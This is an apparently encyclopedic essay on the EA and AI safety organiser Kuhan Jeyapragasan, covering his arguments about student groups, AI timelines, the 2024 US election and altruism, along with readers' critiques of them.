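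These stories are a good reason to distrust the 1 to 20 ratio he guessed, but they weaken his conclusion less than they seem to, because he was prepared to accept a ratio 200 times higher. The groups could produce as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers and still easily meet his threshold. His argument therefore depends much more on the threshold, for which he gave little support. One commenter suggested that groups should at least avoid worsening the existing balance, which the commenter put at about 20 capabilities researchers to one safety researcher. A group could meet that standard while adding 20 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, and whether that would be good depends on how much harm the 20 do.

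Members' later employers do not settle the matter either. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and the US government's AI standards centre among the places members and alumni have gone on to work. OpenAI and Anthropic employ people in both kinds of work, and the page does not specify which kind these alumni do.

### The case for keeping EA groups

Twelve days before Jeyapragasan's post, Rob Gledhill had set out the opposing case in *Why EA Community building* (2023), writing from the perspective of CEA's groups team. He welcomed AI safety groups and agreed that they had attracted talented people whom EA would have put off. But he wanted EA groups to continue because they had a record of success and because "how do I do the most good?" attracts some talented people who would not come to a discussion of AI. He also wanted people with EA values among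 those making decisions at critical moments. Finally, he argued that if the risks from AI turned out differently from what the movement expected, its members would be glad to have a network of people committed to broader ideas.

Gledhill and Jeyapragasan both wanted both kinds of group, so they disagreed less than the titles of their pieces suggest. They differed over which kind the next good organiser should choose. Gledhill warned that if all the best organisers chose one kind, the other would become irrelevant or disappear. That could happen if enough organisers followed Jeyapragasan's advice.

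Later evidence supports university groups in general more strongly than it supports choosing AI safety groups over EA ones. 80,000 Hours reports that in a 2023 survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60 per cent named a specific field-building project among the most important influences on their choice of path. University groups were the most common such answer, given by a quarter of respondents. However, the survey mostly reflects what happened between 2020 and 2022, when many more people reached AI safety through EA, so much of the credit must belong to groups like the one Jeyapragasan had run at Stanford.

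Two accounts from Harvard are more direct. Gabriel Wu, who later led the student group and now works on alignment at OpenAI, says that its organisers kept prompting him to apply for things and that this probably changed what he did. Adam Kaufman credits his job at Redwood partly to a conversation with its chief executive at a joint Harvard and MIT retreat. A funder chose these stories to show that such work succeeds, so they illustrate how a group can change a career but are not evidence of how often this happens. 80,000 Hours also uses the Harvard group as an example, and warns that university groups can easily fall apart without strong organisers.

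Organisers from 13 AI safety groups later agreed that engaging graduate students was important but that most groups found it hard. Harvard and MIT had unusually many PhD students willing to teach, which may partly explain why Jeyapragasan's experience there was more encouraging.

He has not given up on EA groups. His current kuhanj profile lists his work as strengthening democracy and EA community building.

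In the summer of 2023 he also directed people towards government. *Upcoming speaker series on emerging tech, national security* shared an invitation to online talks about US policy careers in AI and biosecurity. In August, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy* listed three fellowships that place people in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks.

### Short and long timelines

All these plans depend on how long it will be before transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Estimates of when it will arrive are called "timelines". Jeyapragasan had begun to wonder whether outreach to students still made sense, and on 30 September 2023 he published a comparison of the reasons for focusing on short timelines and on long ones. He concluded that the reasons for focusing on short timelines were moderately stronger, though some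 people who read his drafts disagreed.

His main reason was that less work will have been done if transformative AI comes early, because there will have been fewer years to do it and governments and other newcomers will have had less time to take an interest. He gave the example of a planner who directs the only 500 people working on the problem and thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 2033 or 2043. If the planner splits them evenly, 250 people will prepare for each date at first, but if 2033 passes without transformative AI, all 500 will spend the next ten years preparing for 2043.

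| Plan for 2023 to 2033 | Total work on the 2033 case | Total work on the 2043 case, if it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 250 people on each | 2,500 person-years | 7,500 person-years |
| All 500 on 2033 | 5,000 person-years | 5,000 person-years |

The even split therefore gives the later case three times as much work. To make the totals equal, the planner has to put everyone on the early case for the first ten years. If the early date were 2028, even that would not be enough, because 500 people can do only 2,500 person-years by then and the later case would get 7,500. Growth in the field would widen the gap.

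The arithmetic is correct, but equal effort is the right aim only under certain conditions. The best split depends on how much good one more year of work would do in each case. If the two cases are equally likely, respond to work in the same way and have diminishing returns, the planner should start with everyone on 2033. But if each doubling of effort brings a fixed benefit, and that benefit is three times as large in the later case, perhaps because slow projects have time to finish, the even split is best. The example also treats each year of work as useful for only one date, although Jeyapragasan thought that much technical safety research and regulation would help in both cases.

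He gave two more reasons to favour short timelines. It is easier to predict which companies and officials will matter in three years than in thirty, so plans for the near term are more likely to be useful. And people can usually adjust if they wrongly assume an early deadline, but may have missed their chance to act if they wrongly assume a late one.

On the other hand, research, policy and international agreements take years, and investments of money or in people grow with time. If AI arrives very soon, perhaps only senior people in companies and governments can affect what happens. Many of those worried about AI were young and would need years to reach those positions, though he guessed they could still find useful work in operations, communications and fields that are easy to enter.

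Jeyapragasan listed outreach to undergraduates and school pupils, his own speciality, among the kinds of work that look substantially worse if time is short. Someone who entered university in autumn 2023 would normally graduate in 2027 and finish a PhD some years later, close to the planner's early date. CBAI had started from the belief that students could contribute quickly, and its case under short timelines depends on that belief. He put running for elected office, starting at the local level, in the same category, not long before he turned to election work.

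A more recent analysis, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, gives less weight to short timelines. It considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research (the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045) and evaluates how much good a given effort would do if each date were right, regardless of how likely that date is. For work to prevent AI from seizing control, this is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if AI does not take over.

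Jeyapragasan had written that the expected value of the future should affect people's plans only through how much they could influence it. MacAskill and Taylor separately estimated part of that influence. They calculated that avoiding a takeover would be worth about 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, largely because a sudden transition in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize extreme power. Cutting the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore be worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. They thought experienced researchers and policymakers who could start at once might well manage the larger cut and should focus on the early case, while funders should focus closer to 2035. For work on improving the future after a takeover had been avoided, they tentatively favoured even longer timelines.

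The estimates are very rough, and Forethought notes that the authors could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day. Their more durable point is that the answer depends on who is asking. Jeyapragasan had also listed age, skills and contacts as factors that should affect it. They agree with him about students, and credit "Kuhan" with the example that outreach in schools and colleges is worth much less if the date is 2027 than if it is 2035 or 2045. A first-year who joined MIT's group in autumn 2026 would still be an undergraduate at the end of 2027.

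## Elections, democracy and practical ethics, 2024 to 2026

Jeyapragasan told a conference panel in 2023 that the coming US presidential election had worried him for some time. According to the transcript, *Community building in effective altruism panel discussion* (2024), he wanted AI safety to be well placed whoever won, and suggested people might advise the Trump campaign. By spring 2024 he was asking people to work on the election.

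### The case for working on the 2024 election

In *The US Presidential Election is Tractable, Very Important, and Urgent*, posted on 29 May 2024, kuhanj (2024) argued that people in EA were neglecting an unusually good opportunity. Some listings of kuhanj's posts date it to April 2025, after the election. The post followed the forum's rules on non-partisanship. It listed critics' complaints about both Donald Trump and Joe Biden and endorsed neither.

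The argument began with how few votes had decided recent elections: 42,918 across three states in 2020, 77,744 in 2016, and 537 in Florida in 2000. Jeyapragasan thought 2024 could easily be as close. Trump led by about one point in national polls and by one or two points in the states most likely to decide the election.

He also thought there were still cheap ways to win votes. Campaign jobs are temporary, exhausting and badly paid, and they do little for a career after a defeat, so talented people tend to work elsewhere. Many of the best organisations were only a few years old. US citizens abroad voted at about a tenth of the rate of those at home, and he thought few people had seriously tried to change that.

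Finally, he argued that the winner might be in office when governments made critical decisions about transformative AI, between 2025 and 2028. Biden had issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Trump had promised to repeal it on his first day. The work would also be over in less than half a year. This fit his earlier argument for planning around short timelines, and it limited the time people would lose if they joined in and turned out to be wrong.

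He had also been involved in electoral politics in 2022, when he encouraged last-minute donations for television ads supporting Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate with links to EA who was running for Congress in Oregon. Flynn came second in the Democratic primary. One reader of the 2024 post said the confident impact estimates made by Flynn's supporters were a reason to distrust the new ones. Another replied that the 2024 race was much closer in the polls.

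### The dispute over the cost of a vote

The post estimated that adding one vote to a candidate's margin in a swing state cost between a few hundred and several thousand dollars, using methods that had done well in randomised trials. A reader multiplied these costs by the recent margins and calculated that someone could have bought the presidency for between $13 million and $600 million, which seemed far too cheap. A commenter called Gil described the number as "crazy low" and objected that the post relied on data nobody else could see.

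kuhanj, in *All of kuhanj's Comments + Replies*, answered that the figures came from trials and from several organisations that did not want him to publish them. He added that much of his case did not depend on donations, because people could also give their time, and because a single event could change many votes. His example was the FBI director's letter about Hillary Clinton's emails shortly before the 2016 election, which the forecaster Nate Silver thought had cost her between one and four points. The letter is good evidence that votes can move quickly, but volunteers have no way to produce an event like it.

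Gil apologised for the tone of the criticism but remained sceptical. Campaigners have an ordinary reason for secrecy, since opponents can copy a tactic once they know it works, but readers still had to take the argument's most important number on trust.

Another commenter tested whether donations would still be worthwhile if the post's estimate of the cost per vote was badly wrong. They assumed that votes cost ten times as much as the post suggested, that half the money would go to states that turned out not to matter, and that each further vote would cost more as spending rose. The first two assumptions raise a starting price of $500 per vote to $10,000. The commenter then supposed that electing the better candidate was worth $10 billion. The first $10 million would buy 1,000 votes, and would be worth spending if those votes had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of deciding the election, because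 0.1 per cent of $10 billion is $10 million.

| Spending | Cost per vote | Votes gained | Chance needed | Chance if all results within 300,000 votes are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | $10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| Next $90 million | $30,000 | 3,000 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Next $900 million | $90,000 | 10,000 | 9% | 1.7% |

The commenter thought the first two rows probably passed the test and the third probably failed. The last column, added for illustration, treats every result from a defeat by 300,000 votes to a win by 300,000 as equally likely. Each extra vote then has a 1 in 600,000 chance of being decisive and is worth about $16,700, so only the first row passes. At the prices in Jeyapragasan's post, by contrast, donations would return at least several times their cost.

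The calculation depends on more than the price of a vote. Extra votes help only a candidate who would otherwise have narrowly lost, so if narrow wins and narrow defeats are equally likely, the chance of a result within 1,000 votes has to be 0.2 per cent. One reader thought the $10 billion figure was far too low for an office that influences trillions of dollars of spending. The commenter replied that the figure had to reflect what donors would pay, and that EA's funders did not have $500 billion to spend even on eradicating malaria. The donor must also be right about which candidate is better. If two groups of donors disagree and buy votes at the same price, their efforts mostly cancel out.

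### How the forecast turned out

The post's forecast held up well even though Biden withdrew in July 2024 and Kamala Harris replaced him. Trump won the national vote by about 1.5 points and Pennsylvania, the deciding state, by 1.7.

Measured in votes, however, the result was less close than in 2016 or 2020. On the official counts, Trump won Wisconsin by 29,397 votes, Michigan by 80,103 and Pennsylvania by 120,266. Harris needed all three states, and her combined deficit in them was 229,766 votes, about three times the equivalent figure for 2016 and more than five times the figure for 2020. Closing that gap would have cost about $70 million at $300 a vote, or about $1.1 billion at $5,000 a vote, if prices had stayed the same and donors had known which states to choose. At the sceptical commenter's prices, $1 billion would have bought only 14,000 votes. Whether donors could have changed the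 result therefore depends almost entirely on the cost per vote, a figure Jeyapragasan could not publish.

He was right about the executive order, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. A reader had pointed out that politicians often fail to repeal what they promise to. Someone later commented to Jeyapragasan that almost everyone in EA had underestimated how much the election would change, citing the cuts to USAID, the US foreign aid agency, which were far larger than all of EA's spending on global health.

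### Civitech and work on democracy

After the election, kuhanj broadened his argument. In April 2025 he wrote that EA organisations and individuals, himself included, could choose their priorities much better. Using US politics as his central example, he argued that they were slow to respond when the world changed and too quick to dismiss a problem because it already received a lot of money or attention.

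One reader complained that the post gave few specifics and again relied on private evidence. Another, arvomm, warned that a movement can also change direction too quickly and abandon sound priorities for each new idea. A third, calebp, thought people prioritised well enough and mostly needed to start more projects and drop the failing ones sooner. Jeyapragasan replied that he had left out his own conclusions to keep the discussion on how people set priorities. That aim is reasonable, but the omission made his claim hard to test, since readers can't tell whether a community has neglected something without knowing what it is.

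In August 2026, Stanford EA's website described him as working on strengthening democracy at Civitech, without giving his role. Civitech sells voter data and tools for reaching voters, including TextOut, a program for texting supporters about anything from a political issue to a lift to the polls. It also runs voter registration by post. Ethan Long, who works at Civitech, writes in *2026 Will Test Traditional Turnout Strategies* that the letters carry a code that opens the official registration website in states that allow online registration.

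Civitech's job advertisement, *Revenue Operations Specialist*, describes the company as a public benefit corporation (one with a stated social purpose) that aims to increase civic participation and help Democratic candidates win. These aims differ because registering more voters increases participation whoever they support, while Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether electing Democrats strengthens democracy.

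His move also fits poorly with his advice at the 2023 panel, where he said the community badly lacked right-of-centre people who could work on AI in a Republican administration. Some commenters on the election post had worried about losing Republican support for AI safety, particularly as Trump had called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". One thought individuals could take part in politics as long as EA organisations stayed out. Jeyapragasan's job is consistent with that rule, but it probably makes him less suited to the outreach he recommended.

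### Increasing altruism

In October 2025 he published *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, a talk he had given to organisers of university EA groups. It began by noting that poverty, illiteracy and child mortality have fallen enormously over the long term, but factory farming has grown. He also cited estimates that between 300 and 1,000 people work on AI for every one who works on its safety. He suspected that much of humanity's moral progress happened because it also served powerful people's interests. If AI reduces the economic value of human labour, the powerful may have less reason to share wealth and political rights.

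He concluded that slightly better donations and a few dozen more AI safety trainees would not be enough. EA usually takes people's altruism as given and tries to make it more effective. He wanted the movement to increase altruism itself, partly because he thought people who care more about others will want to help them effectively. He thought an interest in effectiveness did much less to make people more caring. He also thought that since the collapse of FTX the movement had become so afraid of doing harm that it had lost its ambition, and he called for more of the "heroic responsibility" he had praised in 2022.

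One reader replied that this attitude had a poor record even without FTX. If 100 people each solve 1 per cent of a problem, they solve all of it, but if each tries to solve the whole problem and manages only 0.01 per cent, 99 per cent remains. The reader thought people who feel responsible for everything also cut corners, undervalue management and maintenance, and talk themselves into hopeless bets.

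In a reply that was surprising after the talk, Jeyapragasan said he did not really identify with heroic responsibility, or with the idea that everything is one's own fault, and tried to take the most helpful action within reasonable limits. But he thought people who take too little responsibility do far more harm than those who take too much, and that the harm from too little is harder to see, like the "invisible mistakes" he had described in 2022. His examples were billionaires who do little about poverty and people who never question eating meat.

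The reader replied that the criticism had been about advice for people in EA. Jeyapragasan accepted that the attitude could be risky for people who already put impact first, but he thought most people who identify with EA do not. His concession weakens the case for giving the talk to its original audience, because students who organise EA groups in their spare time are likely to be among the most committed members, and so among the most likely to take on too much.

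The second half of the talk partly addressed that danger. He said he had felt guilty when he first learned about EA, and that the meditation teacher Rob Burbea had helped him act more from generosity and enjoyment. He told organisers that students would rather join a cheerful group with a serious purpose than one run by stressed, guilty people. Another commenter agreed that this might prevent burnout but had meditated for years without being transformed. The commenter also suspected that people are born with a strong drive to help others or acquire it early, in which case groups should look for such people and spend less effort trying to create them.

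### The patient's point of view

A month later, *Humanizing Expected Value* (2025) defended taking a small chance of doing a great deal of good. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Jeyapragasan imagined a disease that will kill five million people within ten years. He can become a doctor and certainly save 500 of them, or a researcher with a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a cure for everyone. The expected number of lives saved is 500 for the doctor and 5,000 for the researcher, yet many people would choose to be the doctor, because the researcher will almost certainly save nobody.

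He then asked which career a patient would prefer. The doctor can treat one patient in 10,000, so each has a 0.01 per cent chance of survival, compared with 0.1 per cent with the researcher. Jeyapragasan argued that an altruist should doubt that his own preference does the most good if the people he is trying to help prefer a different option.

This works because all five million patients are in the same position and would make the same choice. It works less well when those affected know who will benefit. One reader pointed out that a hen now in a cage might prefer a tiny chance of rescue to a campaign to improve the lives of many more hens, because the campaign would help only birds not yet born.

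A second reader observed that a one in a billion chance of saving five trillion lives also has an expected value of 5,000 lives. Most people would refuse to base their decisions on such a chance, a problem philosophers call Pascal's Mugging. Another reader suggested drawing the line where doubts about the numbers begin to outweigh everything else. A third objected that real people almost never know the probabilities, and that a student choosing between treating cancer and studying it can't say which has the higher expected value. That is true, but the student still has to choose, and any choice involves a rough guess about the odds.

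The election was a real example of the kind of gamble he had in mind. While defending the October talk, he had suggested that people in EA were too attached to reliable charities and might do more good through political donations. But in his thought experiment, the researcher knows the chance of success and every patient wants the cure. This leaves out the two hardest parts of choosing a political donation, which are that the donor has to estimate the chance of success from disputed figures and that voters disagree about which result would be better.

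### Community building and AI priorities

His views on student groups have also shifted. In June 2023 he argued for AI safety groups, saying they did not need EA's kind of altruism. By the panel later that year he had moved towards EA groups, because a surprising number of the people most involved in AI safety at MIT either came from EA or joined it afterwards. He thought EA was unusually good at getting people to act on their beliefs. This later view also rests on his own impressions.

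He also told the panel that as AI became a mainstream concern, organisers should perhaps spend less time alerting people to the risks and more time helping those already worried, including people in the middle of their careers. He suggested that people in EA might then be most useful on questions others ignored, such as whether digital minds could suffer. He still held a similar view in 2025, when he endorsed, under the username kuhanj, a list of priorities by William MacAskill that included the welfare of AI systems, AI-enabled coups and the preservation of democracy.

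He has remained confident in university organising since moving into politics. He told the panel that Lennart Heim's summer project at SERI had largely started work on compute governance, which means regulating AI through the computing power it needs. In 2025 kuhanj wrote that university organising had also helped bring about MATS, EA's virtual courses and BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. He thought the movement still gave such work far too little priority compared with research.
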